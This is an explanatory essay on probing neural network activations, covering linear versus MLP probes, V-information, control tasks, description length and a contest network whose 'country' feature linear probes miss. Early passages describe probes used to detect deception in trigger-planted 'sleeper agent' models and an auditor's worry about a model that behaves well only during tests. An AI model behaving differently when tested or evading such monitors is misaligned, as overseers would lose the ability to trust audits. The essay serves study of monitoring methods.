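# Should a probe be as expressive as the model's own later layers?

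## What a failed probe can show

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher chooses a concept, such as whether a sentence mentions a country, and runs the network on many inputs for which the answer is known. The researcher records some of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, then trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the concept from them. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the numbers carry information about the concept. If it predicts no better than a guess that ignores the numbers, the researcher has a null result. This is much harder to interpret, because the concept may be missing or may be present in a form that this particular probe cannot use.

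The difference matters in practice because probes are now used for safety. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes their growing use in monitoring models for toxicity, truthfulness or deception. Researchers at Anthropic applied simple linear probes to "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and the probes detected the coming misbehaviour very well. The signal was unusually prominent, perhaps in part because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar. An auditor who runs such a probe on an ordinary model and finds nothing would want to know how strongly that result suggests the model isn't deceptive.

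### Layers, activations and transformers

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. A stack of these layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A layer's outputs are its activations. A list of 64 activations is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and a "direction" in a network is a direction in such a space.

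The running example is a small MLP from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a contest run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses. Entrants received a network that answers eight yes/no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, a country or a person. A ready-made encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and five layers turn those into the eight answers, each more than 95% accurate. BlueDot told entrants that at one hidden layer, seven of the eight features each have their own direction and the eighth has some other form. The layers after this one, its downstream layers, receive only its 64 activations.

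Large language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back.

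The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions: a head computes a weight for each token it can see, then writes a weighted mix of what it read at those tokens into the stream of the current one. An MLP block works on one position at a time and supplies nonlinear computation of the kind described above. After the last block the model compares the final vector $r$ with a learned vector $u_y$ for every possible next token $y$, which gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

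$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r^\top u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r^\top u_{y'})}$$

A transformer's final step is linear apart from the softmax, so it has the same form as a linear probe. The middle layers don't have to take this form.

### How researchers train and score a probe

The researcher first freezes the model's weights and collects pairs of an activation vector $r$ and a label $y$. A linear probe predicts the label as $q(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wr + b)$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{q(y \mid r)}$ over the training pairs. A separate development set helps to catch overfitting, and the researcher then scores the probe on a held-out test set. An MLP probe is trained and tested the same way but has one or more nonlinear layers between the activations and the prediction. A probe family is the set of all functions that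 a probe can represent, which for the linear probe means the functions given by every possible choice of $W$ and $b$.

Accuracy is the most familiar score, but it misleads when one answer is much more common. For example, if nine texts in ten mention no country, a probe for country mentions that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A third score is the number of bits by which the probe's cross-entropy falls below that of a predictor without access to the activations. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) used this score to estimate that an average English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information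 about its syntax tree, of which their probe could extract up to 28.0 from the language model BERT.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the unit. Many studies subtract the score of a baseline, such as a probe given only the word without its context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that the result can be negative even when the representation holds exactly the information the baseline lacks. Their example is a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such ambiguity is fairly rare, so the baseline scores higher. This section uses a stricter definition of a null result, in which the probe does no better than a predictor given no activations.

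One entrant in the BlueDot contest trained a linear probe for each of the eight features on the 64 activations. Seven of the probes reached an AUC between 0.995 and 1.000, but the probe for "country" reached only 0.487.

### Not encoded, not usable, not used

An auditor who has only that 0.487 to go on might want to draw at least three conclusions from it, some much stronger than others.

The strongest claim is that the concept is *not encoded*, meaning that the activations carry no information about countries and no procedure could recover any, however much computation it used. This claim matters when the activations will leave the auditor's control. A hospital that plans to share text embeddings with an outside firm needs to know that nobody can work out the patients' identities from them, and it cannot assume that the firm will use only linear methods.

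A weaker claim is that the concept is *not usable* by the model, meaning that no setting of the later layers' weights could extract it. An auditor who worries about further training would want to establish this claim, because developers often fine-tune a model after an audit. If no setting of those weights could pick up signs that the model is being tested, then retraining the later layers alone could not produce a model that behaves well only during tests.

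The weakest claim is that the model does *not use* the concept, meaning that its trained weights either fail to extract it or extract it without any effect on the output. Someone investigating a lender's model for discrimination mostly wants to know whether this is true. The applicant's sex may well be present in the activations, and other weights might exploit it, but the complaint is about the decisions this model made.

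A concept must be encoded to be usable and usable to be used, but it can be encoded without being usable, or usable without being used. Other papers draw similar distinctions, usually to warn against reading too much into a successful probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forming a representation from the rest of the network using it, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a model may not rely on a feature that can be decoded from it. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) says more about what lies between encoding and use. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature,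 and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman also compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, which is why success with a small probe is informative. But if the child gets stuck, we learn little about the adult. Yetman therefore advises trying many different probes and, if they all fail, treating this as strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence must depend on which probes one tries. An auditor could have trained a thousand linear probes for "country" on the BlueDot layer from different starting points, and the thousandth failure would have added almost no evidence beyond the first.

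### Where the country feature was

The same entrant also trained a small MLP probe with one hidden layer on the same 64 activations. Its AUC was 0.987 for "country" and within about 0.001 of the linear probe's for the seven other features.

So the concept was encoded, and the model could use it. The second point was clear even without a second probe, because the network answers the country question with more than 95% accuracy and its downstream layers compute that answer from these 64 numbers alone, so they must be extracting the concept. The linear probe's failure showed only that linear probes could not extract it.

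The geometry explains the failure. Projecting a text's activations onto the direction found by the linear probe for "food" gives a single number, which is positive for texts that mention food and negative for the rest. Its distance from zero depends on whether the text mentions a country: it is close to zero for texts that do and far from zero for texts that do not. The square of the number alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. Along the food direction, the texts fall into four groups, in this order: neither food nor country, country only, both, food only. The country texts are in the middle, so no single cut separates them from the others. The four groups are also nearly equal in size (between 365 and 386 texts each, out of 1,500), so the large negative and positive values at the two ends cancel out.

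Another entrant tested whether the network relies on this arrangement. In a two-dimensional plane of the same layer, distance from the centre tracks "country". The entrant moved the activations of individual texts inwards or outwards in this plane and ran the downstream layers. Moving texts without a country towards the centre flipped the network's country answer in 82.1% of cases, and moving country texts outwards flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases or fewer. This also rules out "not used", with better evidence than any probe could give, because the experiment changed the activations and observed the output.

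### Mutual information and V-information

Information theory gives these claims a more exact form. Write $R$ for the activations and $Y$ for the concept. The entropy $H(Y) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$ measures in bits how uncertain $Y$ is before anyone looks at the activations; for a yes/no concept with even odds it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the mutual information is the difference:

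$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

"Not encoded" means that $I(R;Y) = 0$. Mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to get from the activations to the concept, so it is an awkward measure for an auditor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with limited computation may be unable to do so. Hewitt and colleagues add that if one gave every distinct sentence its own arbitrary whole number, that number would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's representation does.

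Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of functions that turn activations into predictions; in a probing experiment this is the probe family. The uncertainty that remains is then whatever the best member of the family leaves over:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[r](y)}\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

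Here $f[r](y)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to the true answer $y$ after it receives $r$, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss the family can reach without seeing the activations, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the V-information. Xu and colleagues require that the family be able to ignore its input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore its input by setting $W$ to zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues observe that training a probe means searching $\mathcal{V}$ for the best predictor, so the probe's test score in bits estimates V-information.

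A simplified version of the country feature shows how much the V-information depends on $\mathcal{V}$. Suppose the four groups of texts are equally likely and lie on a line at $r$ = −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the country texts at −1 and 1. The entropy of "country" is 1 bit. A linear probe predicts $\sigma(ar + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Because the points are symmetric about zero, slopes of $a$ and $-a$ give the same expected loss, and because the loss is convex, a slope of zero does at least as well as either. The best linear probe therefore predicts 50% for every text, so its loss is 1 bit and the V-information is zero. If the probe can use $r^2$, which is 1 for every country text and 9 for every other text, its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The V-information is then 1 bit, the same as the mutual information.

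The result can also depend on the score used. A hard cut at −2 on the same line would classify three of the four groups correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, even though the linear V-information is zero and the AUC is 0.5.

Later layers of a network can increase V-information, the information that a given class of probes can extract, even though they can't increase mutual information. In the BlueDot network, linear probes for "country" are about 99% accurate one layer before the puzzle layer, 43% at the puzzle layer and 96% one layer after it. Most of the linear signal had been in 53 neurons whose values were negative for nearly every text, and the ReLU set those values to zero. The next layer then turned distance from the centre back into a direction that a linear probe could read. An auditor who used a linear probe only on the puzzle layer would have missed the feature.

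For families that can output any fixed probabilities, as the usual probes can, enlarging $\mathcal{V}$ never lowers the V-information. So if the V-information is zero for a large family, it is also zero for every family inside it, but a zero for a small family doesn't rule out a positive value for a larger one. This suggests defining a concept as "not usable" if $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = 0$ when $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all functions that the downstream layers could compute under some setting of their weights. "Not used" concerns only one function in that set, the one that the trained weights compute. A true zero for the whole set would also show that the concept is not used, but a positive value would not show whether it is used.

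### Beyond a constructed example

BlueDot presented its network as an exception to how most networks represent features, so the gap between 0.487 and 0.987 should not be taken as typical. Smaller gaps occur in ordinary language models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations, recorded before it starts to answer, to predict whether the answer will be right. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 on one version of this task and an MLP probe reached 0.76. On a related task, predicting the model's success rate as a number, performance at high reasoning fell more for the MLP probes than for the linear ones. A larger family of probes contains better predictors in principle, but training on limited data does not always find them.

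When a probe fails, the right fix is sometimes to redefine the concept rather than use a stronger probe. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones scored only 62–75%, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. When researchers used the same kind of probe to distinguish "my" stones from "yours", it scored 99%.

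After choosing a concept and a layer, an auditor still has to choose a probe family expressive enough for a failure to count as evidence about the model. A linear probe's failure is not enough in general to conclude that a concept is "not usable", as the country feature shows. The set of all functions is too expressive, because it would count a ciphertext as readable. Pimentel and colleagues proposed an intermediate probe with the same architecture as the model component in question, but others have defended both simpler and more powerful probes.

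## The case for the simplest probe and the case for the strongest

Researchers argued for several years about how powerful a probe should be before anyone proposed matching it to the model. Some wanted the simplest probe that works, usually a linear one, because a powerful probe might succeed by doing the computation itself. Others wanted the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates what the activations contain. Most of the argument was about probes that succeed, but the two positions also lead to different interpretations of a probe that fails.

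### Why the first probes were linear

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the standard reason for using a linear probe. The last layer of the image classifiers they studied is a linear classifier followed by a softmax, so training pushes the network to arrange its final activations so that a linear function can separate the classes. A linear probe at an earlier layer measures how linearly separable the classes already are there. In ResNet-50, they trained probes to predict the image's class after each of 16 blocks. The error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point.

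Null results are also easier to interpret with linear probes. Training one with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. If a linear probe fails on plenty of data, the auditor can be fairly sure that every linear probe would fail, whereas an MLP might have failed only because its training went badly.

At the last layer, a linear probe's failure to find a concept is strong evidence about the model. Only a linear function remains between those activations and the output, so if no linear probe can read the concept there, no setting of the final weights could make the network output it either. The argument is much weaker at earlier layers. Alain and Bengio wrote that any linear separability in the middle of a network is only a by-product of training, and the pressure they described applies to the classes the network predicts, which may not include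 the concept an auditor is interested in. In the BlueDot network, linear probes failed to read the country feature at one layer and could read it again at the next. Still, linear probes succeed surprisingly often. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) observes that these successes don't explain why a deep nonlinear model should be linearly readable at all, and looks for the explanation in the architecture's constraints.

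### Control tasks

Suppose a probe names the part of speech of each word in a text with 97% accuracy. Perhaps the activations encode parts of speech. But perhaps they only encode which word is which, and the probe has memorised from its training labels that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A language model has no reason to encode these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

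$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced. On its first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra tenth of a point could easily have come from its much greater ability to memorise. With only 10 hidden units, the MLP still scored 97.2% on real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

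The method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents it as the check on whether a high score reflects the representation or the classifier. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original word-level version to part-of-speech tagging. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1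 8B.

These precautions guard against crediting the model with something the probe did, but they give very little help to an auditor whose probe has failed. If the score on the real task is at chance, subtracting a control score can't reveal a missed concept. A high control score doesn't show that the probe was strong enough, either. The linear probe on ELMo could memorise tags for most of the words it was given, but memorising tags is a different operation from squaring a projection, which the country feature required.

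Hewitt and Liang ran into this problem on their second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a learned matrix, found 89.0% of these words, and an MLP probe with two hidden layers found 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about syntactic trees "is not available to a bilinear function", and that one might sometimes prefer an MLP. But the bilinear probe had the higher selectivity, 6.6 against 1.9, so a researcher choosing between the two by selectivity would have picked the less accurate probe.

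Selectivity can help interpret a null result when the comparison is with a baseline model rather than with a predictor that has no activations. The linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second contextual layer and 96.3% on an untrained network given the same word embeddings. These accuracies alone give little evidence that training taught the layer anything about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network depended more on word identity and the probe on ELMo more on something the model had learned.

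The control task has also drawn criticism for not measuring the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation plays no part in solving a task with random labels.

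### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this effort by using the probe to compress the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe $p$, this takes $\sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid r_i)}$ bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

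Voita and Titov did this in two ways. Their variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that need little precision. Their online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels with no compression, both sides train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks that end at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

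$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})}$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A concept that a probe can learn from a few examples gets a short code, because the probe starts compressing early.

They repeated the ELMo experiment with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 holds word embeddings with no context.

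| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Across ten versions of the probe at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the random tags took more bits in all ten. The variational code gave similar results and pruned the probe as it trained. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length also separated trained models from random ones. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random matrices, part-of-speech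 accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kbit.

For a null result, description length has the same weakness as selectivity. Any saving over a code that ignores the activations is at most the mutual information. A saving therefore proves that the activations carry information, but the lack of one doesn't prove that they carry none, because the code depends on which probes Alice and Bob agree to use. Take the simplified country feature, with the country texts at −1 and 1 on a line and the others at −3 and 3. If Alice and Bob agree on linear probes, sending the labels of 1,500 texts takes about 1,500 bits, the same as without the activations. If they agree on a probe that can square its input, it takes few bits beyond those needed to learn the rule. The method is more useful when some probe in the family can extract the concept, but only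 with difficulty. The code is then long, whereas accuracy might suggest a near failure or an easy success.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. This was two years before the architectural bottleneck paper. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the concept $Y$. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the probe, the probe's expected loss has two parts:

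$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(Y \mid R)}\right] = H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid R)\big)\right]$$

The first is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities, and it is never negative. So $H(Y)$ minus the probe's loss cannot exceed $I(R;Y)$, and the best estimate comes from the probe with the lowest loss, which they summarize as "Bigger Probes are Better".

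On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict a concept on new data only if the activations carry information about it. The disagreement continues in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), which studies networks trained on molecules and residualises their activations to remove information about the molecule's chemical composition. Gradient-boosted trees, a powerful nonlinear method, could still predict targets that depend only on composition. The paper treats this as a fault of the probe, on the grounds that it was expressive enough to reconstruct the removed signal. But if the trees predict well on molecules they haven't seen, then the removal was incomplete and the trees have correctly detected what was left. Their result is a false positive only if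 the question is whether the information is available in a simpler form.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

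The argument gives the auditor a reason to try stronger probes after one fails. A loss equal to $H(Y)$ yields only the bound $I(R;Y) \geq 0$, which was already known. The failure is evidence that the concept is absent only if there is reason to think the divergence term is small, which is easier to believe of a strong probe than of a linear one. But a second argument in the same paper implies that, for language models, this search should almost never end in a true null.

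### Why the activations keep the whole text

Let $S$ be the input sentence. The argument runs as follows:

1. The activations are a function of the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so $I(Y;R) \leq I(Y;S)$.
2. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Mathematicians call such a map injective.
3. Then some function takes the activations back to the sentence.
4. Applying that function is also processing, so $I(Y;S) \leq I(Y;R)$.
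5. The two quantities are therefore equal.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed the second step for BERT. They reasoned that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to get exactly the same vector. This is plausible, but a trained network doesn't assign vectors to sentences at random, and many of its components do map different inputs to the same output.

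Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the usual design of large language models. For any two different prompts, they treated the distance between the last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. A random initialisation therefore falls outside the zero-distance set with probability one, and they showed that any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, can't move the weights into it.

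They also looked for collisions in real models. They found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts, or in a more targeted search of over 343 billion pairs per model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Reducing the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt one token at a time by running candidate tokens through the model and comparing the results with the recorded activations. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activations at every position in a layer. Recovering the text from the last token's activations alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work.

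The theorem has limits. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are invertible only for activations that come from real inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover networks with non-smooth functions such as the ReLU. The BlueDot network uses ReLUs, so it could lose information. In a decoder-only model, the activations at one position depend only on the text up to that position.

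Within those limits, any concept that the prompt determines is encoded, in the strict sense, in the activations of every layer, so a claim that such a concept is absent from a layer is strictly false. This includes some facts about the model's own behaviour. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines whether it will misbehave, so the first layer already carries that information, before the model has computed anything like a decision. An ideal probe could recover the prompt, run a copy of the model on it and read the answer. It would find nothing only for a concept that nobody could predict from the text. Pimentel and colleagues say that a perfect probe gives insights about language but none about the representations.

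This is the right standard for the hospital that wants to share patient data, and the result is discouraging. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits a language model's hidden states is in effect handling the user's text. The standard is useless to an auditor who wants to know what a model can do with a concept, because the result is the same for nearly every concept and every model.

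In practice, even strong probes can miss information that the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of varying size for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. By the argument above, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. In Turkish, however, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed BERT's apparent deficits, which should be impossible, to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. Even a strong probe's null result may therefore reflect too little data.

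They acknowledged that simple probes might instead measure how easily a concept can be extracted. Citing earlier work by Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, they suggested that a simple probe may reveal whether information has a structure that later users of the activations can easily exploit. They did not try to define ease of extraction, and said only that it must involve more than the number of layers in a probe.

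### Reporting every level of complexity

Later in 2020, an overlapping group, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, argued in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only goal. Maximising accuracy leads back to studying the sentence instead of the model's representation of it. It is equally odd to maximise simplicity, because the very simplest probes do best on a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which word it is. We would then have to conclude that word identities encode more grammar than BERT.

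"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposed training many probes of different complexity and reporting the Pareto frontier, the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. It measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank or size of the weight matrix, and the complexity of MLPs by how well they could memorise shuffled labels. On part-of-speech labelling, the frontier still favoured fastText and one-hot vectors over BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The paper attributed this to the easiness of the task, since looking up each word's usual label already gives 86% accuracy in English. On the harder task of recovering the whole syntax tree, it summarised each frontier by the area it encloses. BERT scored 0.57 in English against 0.40 for fastText, and it led in every language tested except Marathi.

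A frontier of accuracy against complexity is more informative than a single failed probe. For "country" in the BlueDot layer, accuracy would stay near chance for linear probes of any size and then jump once the probe had a hidden layer. An auditor who published the whole curve would show where the concept becomes readable, which a null result from the linear probes alone would miss. However, the curve doesn't show which point on it corresponds to the model's own abilities. A probe that is simple by one measure may not be simple by another, and the authors described how to measure complexity as "a very open problem".

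### Linear probes on random features

People prefer linear probes partly because they assume that such a simple probe can succeed only if the model has already done the nonlinear computation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that this assumption can fail when a layer is wide enough. Each unit of an untrained network computes some arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough of these functions can approximate almost any smooth target. Training a linear probe means fitting those weights, so the probe can succeed on a wide layer even if the network has learned nothing.

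In their simulation, the concept was a point in a square, given by two numbers. A fixed random function turned these into 256 numbers, which an untrained MLP with random weights then processed. They scored the linear probe by $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. $R^2$ rose to about 1 once the MLP was about 100 units wide, as high as for a network trained to output the point.

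To separate the two networks, they also ran the regression backwards and asked how much of the activations' variance a linear function of the concept could explain. With $f(x)$ for the activations and $z(x)$ for the concept, this reverse predictivity is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and offset. It levelled off near 0.2 for the untrained network. For a trained network with 1,024 units, it was 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it did not, although the ordinary linear probe scored 1.000 in both cases. In the untrained network the point was readable, but most of the variation in the activations had nothing linear to do with it.

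Pretrained models fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues used a linear probe to read the positions of people and animals in simple drawings from DINOv3, a vision model. The forward $R^2$ was 0.88 and the reverse $R^2$ was 0.18. With random weights in the same architecture, the forward score was 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe, and the reverse score was 0.02. So training clearly raised both scores at a realistic width of 768, and the simulation's extreme result doesn't directly apply to pretrained models. Alain and Bengio had already found this effect of random weights in a small digit classifier, whose untrained layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

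Because a wide layer gives a linear probe many functions to combine, the finding could strengthen null results from linear probes, but only if the layer is wide enough for the concept in question. In the untrained vision model, 768 features were too few to recover the animals' positions with any accuracy. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that linear probes can also err in the opposite direction. When a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, a linear probe may fail even though the representation is linear in its features.

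### How recent papers choose

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 still begin with linear probes, and several add an MLP as a check. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the usual reasons: linear probes are easy to train, easy to compare across layers and hard to mistake for a network that solves the task itself. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) add that a linear probe introduces few assumptions. They gave models a description of someone turning left and right in a room, and used probes to predict which way the person was facing. MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones, but the models ranked in the same order and accuracy rose and fell across layers in the same pattern with both, so the researchers reported only the linear results.

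That check is enough for comparing models or layers, but not for claiming that information is absent, because that claim depends on the level of the scores, which did change. The text up to each turn also determines the direction, so if the injectivity theorem holds for these models, the information was fully present and the modest accuracy measured how hard it was to read. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from a similar pattern. Linear probes can distinguish true statements from false ones in the early and middle layers of a language model but do worse in later layers, and the paper concludes that the information either has been lost or is no longer linearly separable.

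Comparing an MLP probe with a linear one doesn't always show whether the linear probe is missing something. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal misconceptions before it writes an answer. On a dataset of 565 examples, the MLP probe did worse than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by up to 0.032 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. The datasets differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test of how much data an MLP needs. But the results on the smaller dataset alone would have suggested that there was nothing nonlinear to find, and the paper says that a larger probe or more data might have found something.

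*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) goes furthest in using a stronger probe to support a claim that information is absent. It tests whether the final token of a caption in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, still carries the spatial relation the caption describes. Linear probes on that token did worse than linear probes on a list of the caption's words. The researchers then tried an MLP with two hidden layers. It extracted more than the linear probes in the early layers, but this advantage disappeared by layer 10, and the MLP didn't reach the word-list baseline at any layer. They concluded that the relation is lost rather than encoded nonlinearly.

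The MLP's failure rules out one simple explanation, that the late layers store the relation in a form any small nonlinear probe could read. But "lost" is a strong word for the failure of one MLP design. If CLIP keeps different captions distinct, as decoder-only language models do, the relation is still encoded, but probes of about this power can't read it. The same MLP also did worse than logistic regression on the word lists, so, as the paper notes, a more flexible probe isn't always stronger in practice.

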